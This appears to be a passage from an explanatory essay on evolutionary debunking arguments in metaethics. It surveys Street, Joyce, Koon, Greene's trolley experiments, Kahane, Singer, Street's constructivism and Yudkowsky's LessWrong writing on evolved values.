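2. If realism is true, this history suggests that the moral sense is unreliable, unless we can confirm its reliability by some other means that is not open to similar doubts.
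3. We cannot confirm it by any such means.
4. If the independent evidence suggests that the moral sense is unreliable, our moral beliefs lose their justification.
5. Therefore, if realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified.

This does not lead to general scepticism, because we have no independent evidence that our senses are unreliable. Premise 3 also protects many beliefs with a suspicious history. For example, humans did not evolve to read, and the ability is a by-product of other abilities, but we can check it. If a friend correctly reads back a message you wrote, you have evidence that both of you can read.

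Koon uses an example to show that we can doubt a faculty without knowing anything about its subject. A man named Pete receives a black box that clicks, and a physicist tells him that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then learns from the manufacturer that the box is a defective metronome. He should stop believing that it detects these fields, even though he doesn't know what they are or whether they exist.

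Koon argues that things made or selected for one job are usually no good at others. A heart, for example, pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. A moral sense that selection favoured for promoting cooperation is therefore unlikely to be good at detecting moral truths.

This shows that Vavova's objection is too strong as a general claim, but the example is less convincing when applied to morality. Koon himself gives another example, tree bark. Someone who knew nothing about medicine would not expect it to cure a headache, since bark evolved to protect the tree. But willow bark contains a compound from which chemists derived aspirin, and anyone who knows this should ignore the general rule. Most people think they know something similar about morality, namely that it has a lot to do with how people treat one another. If they are right, promoting cooperation and detecting moral truths are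 not as different as keeping time and detecting fields. Koon says they are not entitled to appeal to this, because they know it only through the moral sense.

A realist may answer that this much is part of what the word "moral" means. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that some basic moral claims, such as that cruelty is wrong, are true because of the concepts involved. Someone who denied them all, on this view, would no longer be talking about morality. McKay objects that we cannot learn what exists from conceptual truths. Anyone who understands the word "mermaid" knows that mermaids have tails, but not whether there are any. Similarly, if cruelty is wrong by definition, we still need to know whether any acts are cruel in this sense, or whether the acts we call cruel only resemble cruelty and are not wrong.

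Koon regards premise 4 as the least secure, because it requires people to ignore their moral intuitions when they judge whether those intuitions are reliable. Some philosophers think that people should instead weigh all their evidence together. Someone who is far more certain that torturing children is wrong than of any premise in the argument might then reasonably conclude that one of the premises is false. Koon replies that Alex may feel equally certain about his geese. But someone who knows has told Alex that there is a 50% chance he is hallucinating. Nobody has a comparable figure for moral intuitions, and how much doubt the evolutionary evidence justifies depends heavily on what we may assume about morality.

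### Could the beliefs easily have been false?

Justin Clarke-Doane argues that learning the origin of a belief, including an evolved moral belief, can undermine it only by giving a reason to doubt that it is sensitive or safe. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, and safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief on the matter.

Most realists think that basic moral truths could not have been different. If causing pain for fun is wrong, it is wrong in every possible situation, so it has no clear meaning to ask whether people would still have believed it if it were false. The belief could turn out unsafe only if people could easily have believed something else, and they could not if selection made the belief almost inevitable. On this view, a good evolutionary explanation of a belief makes it more secure.

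Debunkers usually respond with cases like Darwin's bees. Humans would have had very different moral beliefs if they had evolved like bees, but this does not show that they could easily have had them, since the ancestors of humans and bees separated hundreds of millions of years ago. Cultural differences are better examples for the debunker. McKay cites Matthew Braddock's argument that moral norms could easily have developed differently, because many societies still reject views that liberal democracies find obvious, such as women's entitlement to education. The belief that parents should feed their babies may therefore be safe, while more recent beliefs are not.

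Clarke-Doane's principle itself also has a difficulty. Suppose that Koon's aliens think the forbidden regions had to be forbidden, and that the thorium made their belief inevitable. If the belief is true, it could not easily have been false, but if it is false, it was always going to be false. Learning that the belief was inevitable does not help the aliens find out whether it is true. The same goes for inevitable human beliefs, so safety cannot reassure someone who is unsure whether her moral beliefs are true.

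### Can reasoning correct evolved intuitions?

FitzPatrick thinks debunkers leave out the main reason people hold their moral beliefs. People who condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls can say that it is cruel and unjust and deprives the girls of important opportunities. If these are good reasons, and people believe the treatment is wrong because they grasp them, then they believe it because it is true. Evolution gave people the intelligence to think about such questions, but it doesn't determine their conclusions any more than it determines the conclusions of mathematicians.

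Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed people's values. But when people reflect on one value judgement, they test it against their other value judgements. If selection distorted all the judgements they started with, they are testing distorted judgements against one another.

McKay develops this reply by arguing that people need some idea of what makes acts wrong before they can reason about whether an act is wrong, and he thinks this idea comes from evolved intuition. FitzPatrick suggests that people also learn from emotional experience and can train their emotions to be better guides. McKay asks how they would know which training is the right kind without relying on their intuitions again. He imagines a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. One assistant tells him not to worry because careful reflection will lead him to the right conclusion, but reflection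 will not correct the data.

This comparison is fair only up to a point. A scientist can often find errors by noticing that measurements conflict, and may be able to correct them if the errors do not all lean the same way. Moral reasoning sometimes works like this, as when people reject hostility to outsiders because it conflicts with their belief that suffering matters whoever feels it. Many people have come to do so. But a scientist whose instruments all share one bias will not discover it by comparing them. Similarly, if selection distorted every moral intuition towards fitness, making the intuitions consistent would not remove the distortion.

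Shafer-Landau therefore suggests starting from intuitions that selection did not shape, such as the belief that all people have equal moral worth, which seems to give its holders no reproductive advantage. McKay replies that an intuition probably does not track moral truth whether or not selection shaped it. Intuitions that selection did not shape are suspect because selection is the only process known to produce reliable starting points for knowledge, and drift or accident would produce intuitions at random.

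FitzPatrick could reject the second part of this dilemma, because people may have reached the belief in equal worth by reasoning, in which case it is neither an evolved intuition nor an accident. McKay would ask what they reasoned from. Most plausibly, they began with something like concern for their own families and could find no good reason why other people's suffering should matter less. Their conclusion is far from what selection favoured, but it still relies on the idea that their own family's suffering matters. FitzPatrick is right that evolution does not fully explain such a belief, but to defend it against a debunker he has to defend the idea it started from.

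### The comparison with mathematics

Realists often reply that the same argument would undermine mathematics. Our ancestors gained nothing from knowing calculus or modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. If people can still reach the truth about these subjects by reasoning, they may be able to do so in ethics too.

McKay answers that mathematics and ethics differ in their starting points. Simple mathematical beliefs helped our ancestors because they were true. Suppose two lions go behind a rock and one comes out. Someone who believes that two minus one is zero will think it safe to go and look, and may not live to have children. Mathematicians can therefore reason their way to calculus from beliefs that selection tended to make accurate. People who reason about ethics have no such assurance about their starting beliefs.

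Clarke-Doane objected in 2012 that this kind of example does not establish as much as it seems to. The person was in danger from the lion still behind the rock, and we can describe this without mentioning numbers: there was a lion and another lion, one of them left, and the other stayed. Realists about mathematics believe that there are also truths about numbers themselves, which exist outside space and time and do not affect physical things. Believing that two minus one is one would have been useful even if numbers did not exist, as long as the belief led people to expect the remaining lion. If it is fair to debunk moral realism because independent moral truths made no difference to survival, it seems fair to debunk mathematical realism for the same reason.

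The comparison makes it harder to reject moral realism on evolutionary grounds while taking mathematical realism for granted, although someone could accept the comparison and reject both. Koon's argument offers one way to treat them differently, because people can check calculations against bridges and eclipses but have no similar check for moral beliefs. However, a bridge that stays up confirms what the engineer's calculations imply about steel, and philosophers disagree about whether it also confirms that numbers exist.

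Mathematical realists may also be able to answer the evolutionary argument in a way that moral realists can't. Mathematicians study several geometries that would contradict one another if they all described the same space. A realist can say that each correctly describes a different kind of mathematical space. If every consistent mathematical theory is true of something, mathematicians who avoid contradictions can hardly go wrong, however evolution shaped their intuitions. A moral realist can't easily say this about rival moral systems, because a man can't act on both a system that requires him to spare another man's children and one that requires him to kill them.

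## Rejecting, revising or keeping evolved moral intuitions

Someone who takes the debunking arguments seriously still has to decide what to do with her moral intuitions. Some philosophers would discard only those with a suspicious evolutionary explanation. Others conclude that no moral belief is justified, and then have to say how people should live. A third group keeps evolved values as a starting point, because people have nothing else to start from.

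### The switch and the footbridge

The best-known attempt to discard some intuitions and keep others uses two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but people are much less likely to approve of pushing.

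In 2001 Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered 60 dilemmas, in two experiments with nine participants each. Dilemmas that involved harming someone at close quarters, like the footbridge case, produced more activity in regions linked to emotion and less in regions linked to working memory than dilemmas like the switch case. People who approved of harm at close quarters also took longer to answer, which Greene took as a sign that they had to override an emotional reaction. A later reanalysis by other researchers traced the delay to a few dilemmas that nearly everyone had quickly condemned, so the delay is weak evidence of an override.

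In 2009 Greene and his colleagues varied how the man fell from the bridge. 31% of participants approved when the bystander pushed him by hand, and 33% when the bystander used a pole. Approval rose to 59% when the bystander stood on the bridge but used a switch to open a trapdoor, and to 63% when the switch was somewhere else. Approval therefore depended on whether the bystander used the force of his own muscles, while touching the man or standing near him made little difference.

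In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published a much larger survey of 70,000 people in 42 countries. About 81% approved of turning the trolley in the switch case and 51% approved of pushing the man. About 72% approved of turning the trolley in a "loop" case, in which the side track leads back to the five people and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the way. Here the man's body is the means of saving the others, as on the footbridge, but nobody pushes him. Using him as a means therefore seems to lower approval by about 9 percentage points, and pushing him (together with the other differences between the cases) by another 21.

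The order of approval for the three cases was the same in every country, although the level of approval varied a good deal. In 2022 a separate team repeated the 2009 experiments with more than 27,000 people in 45 countries and found that muscular force lowered approval in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries.

These results make it unlikely that the difference between the cases is peculiar to one culture, but they do not show that selection produced it. Learning could also explain it, since people everywhere learn as children not to push others, while nobody learns a rule about railway switches.

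### What Greene and Singer conclude

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) describes Greene's evolutionary explanation, in which our ancestors lived with hand-to-hand violence for a very long time and selection gave them a strong negative reaction to it. In Greene's explanation, killing someone by throwing a switch is too recent for people to have evolved a similar reaction. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks it does not matter morally at all whether a killer used a method that was available a million years ago or one invented in the last two centuries.

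Greene concludes from these findings that deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, are largely inventing justifications for emotional reactions. Singer thinks the findings are a reason to stop relying on intuitions about particular cases. Both favour utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. On this view, if pushing the man really would save five people and had no other bad effects, the bystander should push him.

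Parfit drew a more cautious conclusion from a different example. Most people would rather have had a very painful operation yesterday than face a less painful one tomorrow. Selection can explain this preference, since an animal can act to avoid future pain but not past pain. Parfit thought this explanation defeats only the argument that the preference must be rational because everybody has it, and leaves open whether it is rational. Kahane thinks this conclusion is too weak when a belief is supported only by an intuition that evolution explains without reference to truth. In his view, such a belief has no support left.

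Losing support for one belief does not provide support for its opposite. If evolution explains why people think that pushing the man is wrong, they may have no good reason to think so, but they would still need a reason to think it is right.

The philosopher Selim Berker objects that Greene's and Singer's argument depends less on the experiments than it appears to. To conclude that people's reactions to pushing are unreliable, Greene and Singer have to assume that the difference between pushing and throwing a switch is morally irrelevant. Brain scans cannot establish this assumption, which is itself a moral intuition that a deontologist may not share. Scarfone (2024) finds Berker's objection convincing in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*.

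Berker's objection seems right about the step from the experiments to the moral conclusion, but the experiments can still be useful to someone who already accepts that muscular force doesn't matter in itself. Suppose a woman is sure of this, but believes she condemns pushing the man because it violates his rights. If she learns that she would approve of the trapdoor, which violates the same rights, she has reason to reconsider.

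### Kahane's objection

Kahane argues that if evolutionary explanations discredit deontological intuitions, they also discredit the beliefs that utilitarians rely on. He begins with an example in which Greene supposes that people feel little for starving children in distant countries only because their ancestors never dealt with anyone so far away. Greene then asks whether people can comfortably say that they ignore these children because of an accident of evolution and are still perfectly justified in doing so.

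Kahane replies that an egoist could say much the same about helping anyone. People also care about the child next door because of an accident of evolution. If that accident makes it doubtful that they may ignore distant children, it should also make it doubtful that they must help nearby ones. People could make the two attitudes consistent by caring about all children or about none, and the evolutionary argument gives no reason to prefer the first.

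Egoism is no less vulnerable to evolutionary debunking. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter point out that selection favours animals that care especially about their own pain and death. This explains why people think they have special reason to care about themselves, whether or not they really do.

Singer believes that utilitarianism escapes evolutionary debunking because selection would not have favoured impartial concern for everyone. He thinks utilitarianism rests on a rational intuition instead. Kahane answers with the case of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own garden. Someone tells him that his garden is not special, so if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. That would be more consistent, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Kahane argues that extending concern from one's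 family to everyone is similarly pointless if the original concern was unjustified.

Utilitarians also need an account of what is good for people. Most say that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and these beliefs are among the easiest to explain by evolution. Kahane suspects that if any values survived a thorough removal of evolutionary influence, they would be far stranger than utilitarianism and might give no importance to well-being.

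### The reply of de Lazari-Radek and Singer

In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended the difference in treatment. They took from Henry Sidgwick the principle that, from an impartial point of view, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. They argued that selection was unlikely to have favoured people who acted on this principle, because they would have helped rivals as much as relatives. They concluded that people must have reached it some other way, most obviously through reason.

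Reasoning did evolve, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer think it evolved as a single, general ability. People who could reason about food and danger survived more often, and the same ability let their descendants discover truths in higher mathematics that were of no use to their ancestors. It may have let them discover moral truths as well. The two philosophers therefore propose trusting an intuition most when it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and nobody can plausibly explain it by evolution or another process unrelated to truth. In their view, impartial benevolence meets all these conditions, while egoism and special duties to relatives fail the last.

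This answers the complaint that they treat similar intuitions differently, but it only partly addresses the example of the man counting grass. The impartial principle is that everyone's good counts equally. It doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of, or imply that it counts for much. Someone who doubts that suffering matters could still accept the principle, because if no suffering matters at all, then all suffering matters equally.

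A utilitarian might reply that the belief that pain is bad has no evolutionary explanation either, because an animal that hates pain already avoids it, and the belief would not make it more likely to survive. But a belief can have an evolutionary cause without being an adaptation. People may believe that pain is bad simply because selection made them hate it, in which case the belief is a by-product of the aversion.

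Scarfone suggests another way of separating suspect judgements from better ones. People have untrained "folk" beliefs about both physics and morality. Many, for example, think they understand how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Physicists do better by stating their assumptions openly and looking for gaps and contradictions. Scarfone argues that evolution discredits moral theories inferred from folk judgements alone, but does not conclude that it discredits all folk moral judgements and no theoretical ones.

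This restriction is useful because it applies to how people justify a theory rather than to which theory they accept. A utilitarian who reached her view only by making her evolved sympathies more consistent would be in the same position as a deontologist who systematised her reaction to the footbridge case. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say they reached their view differently, so their argument depends on whether reason alone can provide a moral starting point.

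### Living without justified moral beliefs

Joyce draws the sceptical conclusion that Singer and Greene want to avoid. He also argues, on separate grounds, that moral claims are untrue. People who say that stealing is wrong mean that everyone has a reason not to steal, whatever they want, and Joyce thinks there are no such reasons.

This leaves the practical question of what to do with moral language. People could give it up, as they gave up talk of witches. They could also keep believing moral claims and raise their doubts only in philosophical discussion. Joyce recommends a third option, which he calls fictionalism, in which people would speak and feel much as they do now but accept moral claims without believing them.

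He compares this with exercise. A man who wants to get fit tells himself that he must do fifty sit-ups every day. He knows that forty-nine would be nearly as good, but if he thought this way while exercising, he would soon be doing twenty. Similarly, a shopkeeper might tell herself that cheating customers is simply wrong, and refuse to consider whether she could get away with it this time, even though she would say she didn't really believe in wrongness if a philosopher asked her.

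Joyce proposes keeping morality as a useful fiction, but his hypothesis that moral beliefs evolved because they helped people resist temptation makes this harder to defend. Someone who knows that her morality is a fiction may lose some of this help when she most needs it. Joyce can answer that people cry at films without believing them, and that habits formed in quiet moments persist under pressure. It is unclear how well a moral fiction would work for a whole society, because no society has tried it.

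Kahane identifies a deeper difficulty for Joyce's recommendation, which depends on there being practical reasons to keep the fiction, such as the benefits of cooperation. Joyce can appeal to these reasons because he thinks only *moral* claims require reasons independent of what people want. For example, a person who wants to keep her friends has reason to do what will keep them. But some realists think that claims about practical reasons are also independent of people's attitudes. If they are right about what such claims mean, and evolution discredits all such claims, nobody can justifiably believe they have a reason to adopt the fiction, or to do anything else.

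### Street's constructivism

Street, a constructivist, avoids scepticism by giving up the assumption that values are independent of people's attitudes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, John Rawls held that the facts about justice depend on the principles people would agree to in an imagined situation where they did not know who they were or what they cared about. For Rawls, this procedure settles what is just, and there are no facts about justice independent of it.

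Street applies a similar idea to all reasons for action. She holds, roughly, that people have a reason to do something if they would judge that they had one after making all their value judgements coherent. A smoker who cares about seeing his grandchildren grow up may therefore have a reason to stop, even if he thinks he has none.

On Street's view, selection helped to produce people's attitudes, and those attitudes determine what is valuable for them. The match between the two is therefore not the unexplained coincidence that it is in her dilemma for realists. She holds that even the badness of pain depends on someone's attitudes.

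Kahane makes a related point about Greene and Singer. The complaint that selection did not lead people to the moral truth makes sense only if there is a truth for their attitudes to miss. A deontologist who thinks that values come from people's deepest concerns therefore has no reason to worry about the evolutionary origin of her intuitions unless she becomes a realist. Kahane finds it odd that a change of mind about the nature of morality could commit someone to pushing the man off the bridge.

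The standard objection to Street's view uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has made no factual mistakes, and all his values fit together. If his reasons depend on his values, he has reason to torture people and no reason to stop.

Constructivists who follow Kant deny that Caligula could be fully coherent. Christine Korsgaard, for example, argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in other people as well as in themselves. Caligula would then be making a mistake by his own standards. Street does not think that valuing something commits a person to valuing humanity. In her view, called Humean constructivism after David Hume, the content of people's reasons depends on the particular values they happen to have.

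Street therefore accepts that an imaginary Caligula with perfectly coherent values would have reason to torture. She thinks this is less shocking than it sounds, because such a being would be very unlike any human. The real Caligula presumably wanted loyalty, admiration and a long life, all of which his cruelty put at risk. Other people would also have good reason to stop the imaginary Caligula, because their reasons depend on their own values and not on his agreement.

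Many people will still feel that something is missing, because they think torture is wrong for Caligula and not just unwelcome to everyone else. Hopster argues that antirealists can explain why morality seems objective at least as well as realists can. On his account, a moral judgement can be objective if it holds from many different standpoints, even if it doesn't hold independently of all of them. The condemnation of cruelty may be objective in this sense among actual humans, but this doesn't help with Caligula, who was invented as an exception.

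A more common problem is that most people's values conflict. Suppose a woman believes that all children matter equally, and also that she should put her own first. She could make her values coherent by giving up either belief. If her other values do not favour keeping one over the other, Street's account does not seem to determine what she has reason to do.

### Yudkowsky on where moral reasoning begins

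In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky (2008) criticises a view he had held about ten years earlier. He had thought that he knew nothing about morality and could not trust moral intuitions that came from evolution, so for all he knew, morality might require the extinction of humanity. He hoped that a sufficiently intelligent mind could work out the answer from nothing.

He came to think that this was incoherent. In outline, his argument is:

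1. To find out whether killing is wrong, a person needs some procedure for answering the question.
2. If she knows nothing at all about morality, she has no reason to think that careful thought is a better procedure than consulting a Ouija board.
3. If she does prefer careful thought, she is relying on some sense of what a good moral argument looks like, and this sense is a product of the brain that evolution gave her.
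4. Her suspicion of evolution also comes from that brain. Evolution seems a poor source of morality because of moral intuitions she already has.
5. If she throws out everything evolution gave her, she therefore throws out her grounds for suspicion too.

Yudkowsky adds a point about meaning that he takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone who thinks that beavers are white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds is not thinking about beavers at all, so he does not have false beliefs about them. Likewise, it is unclear why anyone should call a set of rules morality if it had no connection with anything people could ever recognise as a moral reason. Yudkowsky imagines a stone tablet that commands murder without offering any justification, and nothing would make that command a moral one.

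He still allows that moral intuitions can be questioned. Scientists began with an untrained sense of truth and used it to develop better standards of evidence. Similarly, people can begin with the thought that joy is better than sorrow and later find grounds to criticise that thought.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. It applies to someone who distrusts evolution because it is cruel, whereas Joyce argues that evolution would have produced the same moral beliefs whether or not they were true. One can understand this without relying on any moral intuition, just as Koon's Pete can learn that his box is a metronome without knowing what it was supposed to detect. Yudkowsky could reply that this reasoning also depends on an evolved brain. But our ancestors needed accurate beliefs about predators and cliffs, which gives us an independent reason to trust the brain more about facts than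 about morality. The point about meaning is a better reply to Joyce. Like Vavova's objection, it requires him to explain how anyone could judge that human morality has missed its target without some idea of what the target is.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, one speaker asks how natural selection could have produced creatures capable of love, when elephants starve under the same process once their teeth wear out. The other gives the usual explanations of parental care and friendship. The first accepts them but is still amazed that such an ugly process produced something so beautiful.

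The second speaker replies that the question is circular. Evolution gave people values that include love, and they judge love to be wonderful by those same values. People who marvel at this result are marvelling that their values agree with themselves. A Hungarian child might similarly be amazed that she happened to grow up speaking the language she understands best.

The first speaker suggests calling the appearance of love a "moral miracle", immensely surprising and wonderful in moral terms but not in physical ones. The other agrees, provided they remember whose morality they are using. He thinks explaining love takes nothing away from it. Love had to begin somewhere, so it must have come from something that did not love.

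### Is it circular to trust evolved values?

People who judge their values by those same values will tend to approve of them, so their approval cannot show that the values are correct. Darwin imagined people with the instincts of bees, who would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. They could write as movingly as humans do about how a blind process produced their values, and human readers would be horrified.

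In his dialogue, Yudkowsky uses the circle to account for people's amazement without an independent moral truth. He does not offer human approval of love as evidence for such a truth. The circularity is therefore a serious problem for a realist who wants to prove that human values are right, but less of one for someone who denies that there is any standard for values outside the minds of those who hold them.

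The circle also allows people to criticise their own values. A commenter on *Could Anything Be Right?* compares moral thinking with repairing a ship at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank as long as they stand on the others. Someone can use her sympathy for strangers to criticise her hostility to outsiders, and at another time use her sense of fairness to criticise that sympathy if it leads her to help only people who look appealing. This method can remove conflicts between values, but it cannot find a fault that they all share, such as the general distortion towards fitness that Street says they have if realism is true.

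A commenter on *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* said that Yudkowsky, like the whole culture, seemed very impressed with love, and asked whether this might be a bias. The commenter listed harms that people tend to overlook, including broken hearts, divorces, and the use of love to make demands ("if you really loved me..."), and argued that if love is so valuable, people should treat these harms as urgent problems. One reply was that valuing love is not a belief, so it can be neither rational nor irrational. It is not itself a bias, though it can cause biases, such as wishful thinking about a partner.

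This reply is right about simply wanting love, but admiring love usually involves beliefs as well. Someone who thinks that love nearly always improves people's lives may be mistaken, and her admiration may stop her from noticing.

The commenter's question, whether love is overrated, is therefore a good one to ask of any value that a whole culture admires. However, the harms on the list count against love only because people also value happiness and freedom, and those values also evolved or grew out of ones that did. Asking the question means considering whether to reject or revise one value while relying on others.

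Commenting on LessWrong as Robin_Hanson2, the economist Robin Hanson admitted that childhood experiences had shaped his tastes and values, and that he had no good reason to expect those tastes and values to be especially good. He said he would let them change to the extent that he could. This attitude is reasonable for a taste in music but harder to apply to values in general, because some changes would be for the worse. If an illness threatened to make a man indifferent to his children, he would usually resist it because he loves them, rather than welcome the chance to lose an arbitrary attachment.

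### Is it arbitrary?

Another commenter on *Could Anything Be Right?* argued that Yudkowsky's evolved intuitions are as arbitrary as his stone tablet. In both cases people discover a rule they did not choose, whether in their DNA or carved in stone.

A person who reads the tablet can ask why she should obey it, and she will find no answer on the tablet or in her own concerns. But if she asks why she should comfort a crying child, the child's distress already seems to her to be a reason. The commenter is right that her concern is still accidental, since something else might have moved her just as strongly if her ancestors had lived differently.

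Whether the accident matters depends on what people expect from morality. If they expect reasons that would persuade any intelligent mind, evolved values will disappoint them. Yudkowsky denies that any values could provide such reasons. He thinks no argument would move a mind without values, and a mind with different values would be asking a different question when it decided what to do. He would apparently say that Caligula's cruelty is wrong in the ordinary human sense, even though Caligula does not care about wrongness. Street, by contrast, speaks of what each agent has reason to do, so she has to accept that Caligula has reason to be cruel.

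Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe was terribly lucky to have produced human-like values. The dialogue suggests that if very many sets of values were possible, any particular set was unlikely, but only creatures with human values would consider this one lucky. They can be glad of it, as people are glad to have met their spouses, without supposing that anything guided the outcome.

A more practical form of the complaint is that humans do not all share the same values. Hanson observed that Yudkowsky's intuitions about a desirable future seemed to differ greatly from those of most readers, and saw little point in hearing them without arguments. One commenter asked whether the case for passing love on to future generations would not work equally well for religious devotion, which many people also consider deeply important and beautiful. Keeping evolved values as a starting point does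 not settle such disagreements. People who start from different intuitions may come to agree after hearing one another's reasons, but neither Street's nor Yudkowsky's account ensures that they will.

### One's own child and a stranger's

Street's list of common judgements includes the belief that people owe more to their own children than to strangers, and kin selection is a plausible explanation for it. Suppose a father has saved enough to send his daughter on a school trip abroad, then learns that the same amount would pay for an operation to save the life of a child he will never meet.

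Singer's approach gives the father's special concern no weight of its own, because evolution explains it so easily. A life matters much more than a trip, so he should pay for the operation. Utilitarians usually add that children do better with devoted parents, so a father should not try to love every child equally. This would justify reading to his daughter at bedtime instead of to a child who needs it more, but it would not justify the trip. Kahane would point out that the evolutionary argument alone does not support paying for the operation either. If the father's concern for his daughter is suspect, so is the concern for children in general that made the stranger's life seem important.

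For Joyce, strictly speaking, the father has no moral duty to either child. He still loves his daughter, and the thought of the other child dying may distress him, so he can decide by what he cares about most. If he adopts morality as a useful fiction, he will probably include a rule that parents must look after their children, because families and neighbours depend on one another to keep it. Whether he should include a demanding rule about strangers depends on how useful it would be to him, not on whether it is true.

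On Street's view, the father should ask what his own values imply once he has made them coherent. He may believe both that he owes his daughter more than he owes other children and that a child's life should not depend on where she was born. Many people who hold both beliefs would conclude that he may save his daughter first if she and another child are both drowning, but should not put her holiday before another child's life. Yudkowsky's approach would lead him to consider the same two intuitions and see which arguments still moved him after reflection. Neither approach requires him to ignore his love for his daughter just because it evolved. But if another father's values still favoured the holiday after full reflection, Street would have to say that this father had made no mistake.
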